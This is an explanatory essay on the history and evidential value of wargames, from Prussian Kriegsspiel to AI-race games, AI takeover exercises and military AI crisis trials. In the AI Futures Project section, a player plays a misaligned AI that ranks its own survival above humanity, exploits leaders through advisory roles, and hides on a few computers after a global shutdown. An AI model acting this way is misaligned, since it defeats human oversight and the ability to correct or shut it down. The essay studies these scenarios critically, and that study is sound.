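# Wargames and simulations of AI races, crises and takeovers

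## What a wargame is and what it can show

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or rivalry and face the consequences. Prussian officers made it a regular part of military training in the nineteenth century, and American officials used it during the Cold War to think through nuclear crises. Researchers now use it to think about races to build advanced AI first, in which safety work may slow competitors down; military crises in which commanders rely on AI; and AI systems escaping human control. As with nuclear war, hardly anyone has experience of these situations, and a game supplies a kind of experience. Wargamers had argued for decades about how much that experience is worth as evidence before they turned to AI.

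Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) borrows the game designer Peter Perla's definition, in which a wargame does not operate actual forces and the players' decisions shape events that in turn shape their next decisions. American joint doctrine, which Appleget, Kline and Burks quote, also requires people who make decisions and respond to the consequences. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario as the four ingredients of a wargame. She admits that the list fits past games poorly, and her own archive of them ranges from board games to officials talking around a table.

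A wargame differs from related methods in its loop between decision and consequence. In a written scenario, one author decides for every side. A forecast gives a probability that anyone can later score against events, whereas a game produces one course of events and no probability. A computer simulation without players can calculate results from inputs thousands of times, but no person makes decisions in it, so Rubel does not call it a "war game". (Whether language models can stand in for the people is disputed.) Rubel also excludes discussions whose only record is what the participants said, and calls such an event a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". By his test, a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario in assigned roles, counts as a wargame only if they commit to decisions and somebody works out the consequences.

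### From the map table to the crisis room

In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian lieutenant, showed the general staff the Kriegsspiel ("war game"), which his father had begun. Two sides wrote orders for troops on a map. An umpire moved the pieces, told each side only what its troops could see, and decided the outcome of fights with dice and tables of losses. *A Research Project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel* describes it as a command-post exercise in real time, meaning that officers practised giving orders while events continued.

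Adjudication is the umpire's decision about what the players' moves lead to, and the Prussians soon disagreed about how to do it. Rules multiplied to cover every detail of movement and combat. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, many players exploited those rules to win instead of studying military problems. In *The Tactical War Game* (1876), Colonel Verdy du Vernois proposed replacing the rule charts with the umpire's own expertise. Wargamers still choose between his "free" game and the "rigid" one, which follows fixed rules. Fixed rules treat similar moves the same way, and an outsider can inspect them. A free umpire works faster and can handle moves that the rule-writers didn't foresee, but the umpire's beliefs about war then affect the outcome. Political games mostly have to use free adjudication, because no table gives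 the odds that a government will back down.

Helmuth von Moltke trained officers with wargames throughout his three decades as chief of the Prussian and German general staff, and German officers passed the practice to Japan, as Wong recounts in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, credit the American navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. Those games also repeatedly pointed to the need for island bases on the way to the Philippines, but Rubel notes that the navy took many years to abandon the idea of sailing straight there from Hawaii.

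Wargames began to include the decisions of political leaders in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to advise the US Air Force. Its mathematicians and social scientists built the "Cold War Games" to understand how nuclear weapons had changed international politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) calls these the first political-military simulations. Crisis games, which are wargames about governments' political and military choices, descend from them.

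Usually, a control group writes an opening scenario. Each team plays a government from its own room and debates until it settles on a move, which includes its actions, its messages and its orders for contingencies. Control compares the moves, decides what happened, plays every country that has no team, and hands out a new situation, often set later in time. After the last move, everyone meets for a debrief and the teams learn what the others had intended. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a wargaming blog, explains why superpower crises suited this format so well. Two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so control could play the other countries. And because the stakes were high and time was short, the decisions fell to a few top leaders, whom a small team could represent.

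Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize for work on conflict and cooperation, helped run games of this kind for American officials, including a series on Berlin in 1961. RAND's brochure *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of the Washington–Moscow hotline to a RAND game that year, though RAND has an interest in taking credit for it.

### Schelling's argument

In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), Schelling says that games motivate people and let officials try out policies they would not yet dare to propose. Officials can also mock their own government's policies while playing a role. He considers all this useful, but says it doesn't show that games produce results a careful analyst at a desk could not have reached.

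Schelling's further reason is that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An analyst who plans for both sides can give the enemy only moves that the analyst has thought of, and spending more time on the plan doesn't remove that limit. An opponent thinks of different moves and wants to win. The opponent also sees only the other side's moves, not the intentions behind them, which matters because moves in a crisis are often messages. In Schelling's example, the 1962 blockade of Cuba, even the choice between the words "blockade" and "quarantine" was part of what Kennedy was trying to convey to Khrushchev. The sender of such a message knows what it means and so will find it hard to notice how else it could be read.

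The argument shows that one mind is not enough, but the second mind need not be playing a game, since a hostile reviewer of the plan would also think of different possibilities. In a game, the opponent also responds to the plan and the planner has to respond in turn, so by the third exchange both may face a situation that neither would have described in a memo. The benefit is smaller when the opponent is played by a close colleague who shares the planner's blind spots. Schelling debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games with two RAND colleagues in a series of drafts in 1964. One of them, Robert Levine, thought the issues still so relevant that he reissued the whole exchange as Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

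### Teaching, exploring, analysing

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) divides wargames into those that educate and those that answer a question. It divides the second group into games that explore a new problem and games that researchers play many times to draw inferences.

A teaching game succeeds if the players leave better prepared. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to ask formally for federal help in a disaster rather than wait for it. But games do not always succeed. Perla and McGrady point out that a hurricane game the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help when Hurricane Katrina struck.

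An exploratory game is meant to reveal possibilities that nobody had listed. Most games about the future of AI are exploratory, including Intelligence Rising, in which players lead governments and companies developing advanced AI.

An analytic game is closer to an experiment. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game that they could record and rerun with one variable changed. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) was one of a set of games that its organisers had run around the world for two years to compare how players from different countries behave in the same crisis.

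### Three premises

Suppose a team playing the American cabinet answers a blockade with air strikes, and the umpire rules that a wider war follows. To conclude from this that a real blockade would probably end in war, we have to assume that the players chose roughly as the real cabinet would, that the umpire's ruling resembles what would really happen, and that the result doesn't depend on this particular group or run (one complete playing of the game).

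Players may not choose as real leaders would, because they know that nobody will die. Rubel reports that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, partly because the game stops at a known point and they have no reason to save ships for later. In Cold War games, the American side kept losing its amphibious groups because players had left them in exposed positions. Yet some of the RAND evidence points the other way. Emery told a Hoover Institution audience that players who had called for bold action in their publications acted with extreme caution once they had to make the decision themselves, even in a game. So no standard correction can be applied to game results. The obvious check is to compare games with real crises. Averch and Lavin attempted this with three RAND games in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964), looking among other things at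 escalation, the step up from one level of violence to the next.

Perla and McGrady offer the fullest defence. A game, unlike a novel or a briefing, makes people responsible for what happens, and they argue that the brain treats this more like experience than like reading. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". Even if games do absorb players in this way, the players may still lack the knowledge, advisers and domestic enemies of the people they are playing. Panda and Reddie make a more modest claim, which is easier to accept. They say that decisions with consequences are arguably more realistic than answers to a survey. They also regard the debrief as essential, because the value of a game that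 people play once or twice lies largely in how and why the players decided.

**Do the umpire's rulings match what would happen in the world?** In a free game, Rubel explains, the umpire sometimes knows what situation the sponsor wants next and chooses battle results that would produce it. This is legitimate in a classroom and can still expose defects in a plan, but it cannot show who would win. Rubel saw an example in the Naval War College's Global game of 2000. The game's directors pressed the small cell playing the national leadership to decide fast, and the commanders below struck first and won decisively. The official verdict strongly endorsed fast, networked command, even though the political decision had been fast because of the directors' pressure.

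Fixed rules also cause problems. In a board game that Rubel describes, a weak fleet could score only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It did so five times in a row, a chance of about three in ten thousand, and crippled a stronger enemy. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a player complained. Rubel recommends fitting the game to its purpose and trusting only the parts that the designers had to get right for that purpose. For instance, when officers in a game pass messages through a real chain of command, analysts can treat the communication as data because it is real even though the war is simulated.

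**Would another group, or another run, have ended differently?** Emery found that in the RAND games the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. Someone who watched only one division would have confidently drawn the opposite lesson from someone who watched only the other. A single run is also weak evidence of how often an outcome occurs. An outcome that would occur in just 5 per cent of runs can still occur in the only one held, and the participants would have no way of knowing that it was rare.

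Repeating the same game is the natural remedy, and the designs by Niblack and Kanter and by the Hoover Institution aim to do this. Pooling results from different existing games is a poor substitute. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a result more weight the more often it appeared across different games. The same senior experts attended one game after another and repeated their opinions, so results recurred partly because the same people were present. Repetition also doesn't correct an umpire's mistaken rule, since more runs only measure that rule's effect more precisely.

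Exploration needs much less than this. A game can support the claim "this could happen, and our plan has no answer to it" even with unrepresentative players, a single run and a rather poor umpire, provided that somebody can check afterwards, outside the game, that the move is feasible. The state agency could confirm that it had to ask for help by looking up the law, without running the game ten times. However, an exploratory game doesn't measure how likely an outcome is, and a danger is no less serious because it didn't come up in play.

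### Midway

In early May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto's staff gathered aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse the capture of Midway, an operation meant to draw out and destroy the American carriers. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, was the head umpire. During the game, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and a dice roll gave them nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* was still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in the next stage of the game. A month later, American aircraft sank both carriers and two others, and writers have since told the story as a lesson about arrogance.

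The parable is weaker than it looks. The bombers in the game flew level at high altitude, and the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that real B-17s from Midway made almost exactly this attack and hit no ships. Dive bombers did the damage in the real battle. Rubel therefore thinks the umpires were "perfectly justified" in throwing out a freak roll, since the correction brought the game nearer to reality. The sources are also thin. The Museum's curator traces the story to one eyewitness, the airman Fuchida Mitsuo, whose book on the battle contains several errors that historians have since exposed. Hanson's *Improving Operational Wargaming* (2016) adds that Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya, was the umpire whose ruling Ugaki reversed. That helps a little, but the two witnesses were hardly independent. Hanson also names *Akagi* as the carrier that came back,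 which does not fit his own statement that the ship never sank.

A less famous ruling did more harm. Hanson, drawing on later histories and a Japanese officer's memoir, reports that the player commanding the American side brought his carriers in early, on the exposed flank of the Japanese force, and badly damaged it. An umpire declared the move "impossible" and removed the threat, despite the player's tearful protests. In the real battle of Midway, the American fleet attacked from essentially that position. It was there because American codebreakers had read Japanese signals, which nobody in the game had modelled, so the game did not usefully predict the battle. The game was still valuable because one player had found a feasible move that would wreck the plan, but the umpire ruled as though the question were whether the Americans were likely to make it.

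The warning still had some effect. Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet ambushed them while their planes were away over Midway, and by Hanson's account he ordered Admiral Nagumo, who commanded them, to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes. Nagumo did not keep to the order. The same navy had run a more honest game eight months earlier, when it rehearsed the attack on Pearl Harbor in September 1941. The officer playing the Americans, an intelligence specialist on the United States, spotted the attackers, broke up both waves and sank two carriers, and the planners changed the route.

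### SIGMA and Proud Prophet

The SIGMA games on Vietnam, which the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran from 1962 to 1967, come much closer to meeting the premises. The agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a four-day game in April 1964 with three teams of about fifteen, two moves and free adjudication. Players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) finds that the American team bombed North Vietnam, the bombing failed to break it, and the war dragged on throughout the series, even as the scenario, rules and players changed. According to A Horse of Peas (2009), one 1964 game ended with 500,000 American troops in the country after five years of fighting. Bundy thought the conclusion "too harsh". The actual number of troops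 peaked above 500,000 in 1969.

This is about as good as game evidence gets on the American side's choices, because several players were the real decision-makers and their teams chose the policy that the government later adopted. The Hoover Institution says that the games accurately predicted the dates on which the bombing campaign would begin and the Marines would land at Da Nang, but players who were already weighing such plans as officials could have brought their timetable into the game. The games are weaker evidence about the enemy's choices, because Americans made those too. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster 1985) reports that General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam in a game in the late summer of 1964.

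The central finding, that bombing would not work, depended heavily on the umpires, who had to decide how much punishment North Vietnam would absorb because no team could discover it. Critics objected to how they judged this. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. As late as 1966 the American team and the umpires were still arguing about whether and when bombing would bring the North to negotiate. Agreement across several games does not settle such a complaint when one agency ran them all, because an assumption shared by its umpires would produce the same agreement. The war later showed that the umpires were right. In 1964, though, a sceptic could reasonably have asked for evidence about bombing from outside the games, and the right response to the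 games would have been to look for it.

At least two players, CIA director John McCone and under-secretary of state George Ball, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was contemplating air attacks that a recent wargame had shown to be ineffective. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

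Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame held in June 1983, is usually said to have changed policy. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, took part, and in the game limited nuclear strikes grew into general nuclear war. The political scientist Paul Bracken, who also took part, later wrote that the shock led the Reagan administration to drop its talk of limited nuclear war and several of the ideas behind it. It may have, but mass protests against nuclear weapons and a war scare with Moscow that same year could each have had the same effect, and a participant's recollection is not enough to tell which did.

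## Games and models of AI races and takeover

Nobody can yet compare games about advanced AI with real events, as historians eventually could with the SIGMA games and the Vietnam War, so it matters more to know whether a result came from the players, the umpire or the rules. Two of these games are fairly well documented. Intelligence Rising is about the AI race between states and companies. The other, by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, has one player act as the AI.

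### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as role-play with almost no rules. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) review more than 30 early events and acknowledge that the outcomes of the unstructured games depended heavily on the umpire's view of the world. The stories also varied so much that the designers struggled to see patterns. They therefore wrote rules for AI research but kept the politics free-form.

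Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. Teams invent their own actions. For example, the American team might publicly offer more visas to AI researchers and the Alphabet team might open a research centre in Africa, while the Chinese team secretly sends hackers to steal Alphabet's research. Each team has only two actions per turn, so an American team that uses both to try to win the next election has none left for AI. The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, requires at least one of the two actions to be public.

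Each team also has points of "talent", which stand for researchers, data and computing power. It spreads them across a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries lead to which others, and may keep this research secret. One branch covers language and knowledge of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Early discoveries bring immediate benefits. For example, a general language model gives the team another point of talent, and automated propaganda adds to its soft power. The top level contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

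Teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's. The umpire then resolves them all together with six-sided dice, on which a five or a six is a success, and handles secret moves privately. In the 2020 rules, a team rolled one die for each point of talent on a project. Research is thus close to a rigid game in the Prussian sense. Hacking is closer to a free one, because the umpire considers each side's cyber power and decides what a successful attack achieves. Once the moves are resolved, the umpire narrates the next two years. Teams also have hard power, soft power and a budget, and they share a global stability score, which falls when they attack each other or when nobody deals with the harm that new AI products cause.

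A team can win by safely building transformative AI or by keeping one of its powers three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if anyone builds transformative AI without enough safety work.

### Forty-three games, three umpires

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. Their evidence is mainly the memories of three umpires, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. Each listed the patterns he had noticed, and the three then sorted their lists into clusters with the help of a colleague who had not run any of the games. They had report forms for only 17 games, so "most games" in the paper is usually an impression rather than a count.

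More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn. The umpire then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and a single unsafe system led to a bad ending, so each additional system made a good ending less likely. If each of three systems has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, all three will be safe only 51 per cent of the time. The umpire could also make a tie more likely by announcing a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which every team could then use.

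Blocs formed along national lines, and here the players' own choices explain more of the result. Those playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning at the same table, although the umpire had presented them as separate teams. The American government team had to win over its companies, which often acted without its knowledge. The umpires also found that governments took over companies more easily in China than in the United States. But the umpires had themselves made American takeovers harder by requiring extra dice checks for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. Those checks may well reflect American politics accurately, but they built the difference into the rules of the game.

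In quite a few games the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few the players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. Cutting off the chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain the attacks by arguing that, unless a treaty already protects it, a country can see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its existence, so even a very risky attack may seem justified. Readers can assess that reasoning without playing the game, but how often players act on it is harder to interpret, because the game stops soon afterwards and the attacker never has to face the consequences.

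Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When one did, the umpire could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Most of the games that ended well had early cooperation, and some had a pause before the top of the technology tree. No team that was ready to release transformative AI ever held it back because of an imminent safety concern, although the umpire explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

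This is the most striking result in the paper, partly because many of the players worried about AI. In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Such players might be expected to be more cautious than a real company, so their haste seems worrying. But they also knew that the game was nearly over, and that if they held back they would not find out what happened. Giving players the same situation with several turns left would help to show whether the approaching end of the game caused their haste.

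The players were also mostly European and American. In these games, China acted more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but this may be evidence of little more than how Western players with an interest in AI imagine the Chinese government.

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped to design the game, ran it and then wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that their involvement pushed the stories in particular directions. They compared notes throughout the four years, so their observations are not independent. Some of their influence was deliberate, since they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Governments mostly reacted late, and stability could fall from seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth turn. The players could have prevented this, so the result is still informative, but the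 rules made it likely. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and were surprised when real progress was closer to the game than to their forecasts.

Research cited by Avin and colleagues still gives some reason to take the players' choices seriously. In studies of real conflicts, people who acted out the roles together predicted the actual decisions much better than experts who had only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. The researchers could score those predictions because the decisions were known. The advantage may not carry over to a situation that no government has faced, with players who know little about one of the two main governments.

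### Someone has to play the AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams build the AI and a dice roll settles whether it is safe, whereas in AI Futures Project's exercise the AI has plans of its own. The project's *About Us* describes a four-hour event for 8 to 14 people that starts in an imagined April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and is running its own copy. The organisers chose this starting point because they think it is the last moment in their scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction.

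That scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was only their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Adler (2025), in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a simulation with a dozen people, whose roles included a president, his chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months of AI progress in the scenario. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as their developers want. His roll produced a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend.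 It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most runs end with superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Cyberattacks happen in every run, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. The starting position explains some of this, since a game that opens just after a theft of model weights is likely to involve more hacking.

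About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. Its writers say that researching the scenario and running the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about such futures. That is a good use of an exploratory game, but it also means that the scenario and the exercises cannot confirm each other, because the exercises start from the scenario's world and keep to its timetable, and the same group wrote the scenario and runs the games.

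Two variants show how much the starting position can affect the outcome. In one, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, while the American government and the companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won that game easily. China had less computing power and influence to bargain with, and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. It also had only about nine months before superintelligence would arrive.

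The American success shows at most that a US government determined to get a pause might be able to get one, since the variant assumed that determination. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a similar course, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but one easy win under that assumption adds little to the case that this could happen. The Chinese failure is harder to interpret. The Chinese team had little leverage by design, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought that it could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. If several bolder teams also failed, lack of leverage would become the better explanation.

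The assumption that AIs would be persuasive also had large effects. Once the AIs were good enough, every leader needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used that position to exploit conflicts between the humans. One participant doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the game. Players cannot find this out by playing, just as they could not find out the effect of bombing by playing the SIGMA games. Experiments on persuasion can provide better evidence.

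A deeper problem is that no human can play a superintelligence. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. *AI 2027* compares guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. A human playing the AI can still surprise the other players, as Schelling wanted an opponent to do, but only with moves a human could think of. The game is therefore least useful for anticipating the moves that make superintelligence worrying.

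The umpire can respond by ruling that the AI finds a way. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, from the newsletter The Real AI, describes an exercise in Washington in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI around the world by unplugging all the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end the players largely agreed that they had lost because the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by some method they could not imagine, although no move in the game had established this.

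The chess comparison gives their verdict some support, since one can expect a grandmaster to win without knowing how. But a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent amateur. The players needed to know how much an AI could do with a few hidden computers against a world that was alert to it, and agreeing that the AI is very intelligent doesn't answer that. The story also raises two problems that governments could examine now. The shutdown was slow, and it removed the AI systems that might have helped to fight the rogue one.

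If a human playing the AI in one of these games finds a way to take control that would also work outside the game, a more capable system could presumably find it too. But a human's failure to find one offers little reassurance, because a more capable system might still succeed.

### A race in arithmetic

Changing only one assumption in a role-playing game is difficult because the players vary too. A mathematical model makes this easy, and even a tiny one with invented numbers can be useful.

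Two equally matched countries are each building transformative AI, and only the first system finished affects the outcome. A country can take care, which gives its system a 90 per cent chance of being safe, or rush, which lowers the chance to 60 per cent. If only one country rushes, it finishes first; otherwise, each has an even chance of doing so. A country values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The table shows the expected value for a country under two assumptions about how it values a safe victory by its rival.

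| Own choice / rival's choice | Rival's victory worth 0 | Rival's victory worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Care / care | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Rush / care | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Care / rush | 0 | 0.30 |
| Rush / rush | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The top right figure, for example, is 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.675.

If losing is as bad as disaster, each country does better by rushing. It gets 0.60 rather than 0.45 if its rival takes care, and 0.30 rather than 0 if its rival rushes. So both rush and each gets 0.30, although each would have got 0.45 if both had taken care. The chance of disaster rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Neither government in this model underestimates the danger, so warning them about it would change nothing.

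If losing is worth half as much as winning, a country no longer gains by rushing against a careful rival. Rushing is still the better reply to a rival who rushes, so with these numbers a country will take care only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Rushing against a careful rival stops being an advantage when losing is worth a third as much as winning.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their games that rival states need an agreement protecting each other's autonomy, and strong verification to back it up. Protecting the loser's autonomy makes losing less bad, and verification gives each side grounds to trust that the other isn't rushing. This model suggests that states would need both, because trust has no effect as long as losing is as bad as disaster, and a milder defeat is not enough if each side still expects the other to rush.

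Evolutionary models don't assume that anyone calculates like this. In a simple version, many developers meet in pairs and copy whichever strategy has been doing better. With the figures in the right-hand column, everyone ends up careful if more than two-thirds of them start out careful, and everyone ends up rushing if fewer do. A regulatory penalty of 0.05 for rushing lowers that threshold to about 44 per cent, and with any penalty above 0.15 care spreads from almost any starting point. If losing is as bad as disaster, the penalty has to be above 0.30 to have that effect. The penalty must also apply to every developer, and no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese companies.

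The countries in such a model can take only the actions the modeller has included. Players in the games thought of stealing the leader's weights, blockading Taiwan and cheating on a treaty, none of which the model allows. A modeller can add an attack by the losing side as a third option, but may not think to do so before seeing players choose it. We can't learn from either models or games how Washington or Beijing would value coming second. The modeller has to assume a value, and in the games it depended on the people playing the two governments.

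## Crisis exercises on military AI and advanced AI

Intelligence Rising compresses years of AI development into a few hours. A crisis exercise usually covers days or weeks, and its players decide what a government should do about something that has already gone wrong. Some exercises are about weapons that act without human approval. Others are about very capable AI that a rival is building, criminals are misusing, or nobody controls any longer.

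### Weapons that decide quickly

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) draws on a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. All of them have AI and autonomous systems, which can act without a person approving each step. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

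In this game, Wong says, the machines escalated in ways the humans didn't expect and couldn't manage. The researchers had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only one another and that nobody would care much. But the fighting went on to kill people, and she remembers it as "a different game after that". Players also signaled their resolve to the other side by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

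Switching weapons to autonomous mode can signal resolve because it gives up the choice to hold fire. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade by unmanned craft programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the blockading government announces that it has switched the craft to autonomous mode, its threat is easier to believe because it can no longer back down at the last moment. For this to work, the craft must behave predictably and the approaching navy must know that they will. Even then, the lack of human control that makes the threat credible also makes a mistake hard to stop. RAND reports signalling and unintended escalation as separate results, but the first could plausibly lead to the second.

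The RAND study draws conclusions about deterrence that go beyond its game. It predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm things down. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). One side slows its attacks to make room for talks, but the other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every opening, press forward. He also imagines NATO using swarms of drones against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive an invading force out of the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same air defence and command networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was preparing to disarm it and might use nuclear weapons while it still could.

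Readers can judge these arguments without the game. The Kaliningrad argument depends little on autonomy, since missiles fired by people could destroy the same radars. Laird notes that Moscow already sees American precision weapons as this kind of threat. The argument about signals depends on autonomy, but a tabletop game can't establish it, because the machines in such a game behave only as designers, umpires or players decide. Sacks nevertheless writes that recent wargames "have demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than humans do. RAND lists that claim among its implications for deterrence, not among its insights from the game.

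RAND calls the report exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often governments would lose control of a crisis in this way. The report suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians. Those cases would be better evidence of how such systems behave.

### A trial with 29 players

*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial in early 2023 by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised the fictional Green State, which had promised to defend its ally Orange State against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

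The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate that described how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government and presented the two rivals as evenly matched. The other group knew that Purple had such systems but not how extensive they were. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had fixed in advance so that the crisis would get worse whatever the players did.

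In the first round, each player picked three of 24 possible responses, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Purple then fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, Purple struck Green itself, including its early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

In their final military response, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes than players who did. They argued that a hard blow would prevent a larger war, while the informed group kept its strikes limited and tried to leave Purple a way out. Knowing about the AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' initial strategy, to which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or to how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

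CSIS takes the lack of difference in the early crisis as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The trial could not test this, because both groups faced a rival with AI. For future work, CSIS proposes adding a comparison group whose rival has no AI.

The trial was also small. With 14 or 15 players in each group, a standard test would miss a large effect more than a third of the time, even if not knowing about the rival's AI raised the share of players choosing a forceful option from 30 to 70 per cent. The one significant result on escalation could be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and if the information had no effect, six independent comparisons would still have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. Players in each group also talked to one another before choosing, so one persuasive player could have changed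 several answers.

These results don't contradict RAND's, because a crisis can involve both cautious leaders and fast weapons. In RAND's game, autonomous systems took actions, and their speed affected what happened. The CSIS trial measured whether experienced people choose differently when they know less about a rival's AI. Its participants had time to talk, and because Purple followed a script, no chain of reactions between machines could develop. CSIS expects that no senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm. That is probably right, but a conflict could escalate at machine speed even if leaders handed over only the decision to return fire.

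In discussions during the trial, some players also raised a danger that neither set of numbers measures. They worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information, and so giving Purple's leaders worse advice just when the crisis was most dangerous. An ordinary military plan might treat those communications as an obvious target.

### The day after

RAND's "Day After" exercises are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers disagree about the definition, but AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Ten to sixteen participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the participants on a crisis set 12 to 18 months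 in the future. They debate what to recommend, then receive a second briefing, usually with worse news. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

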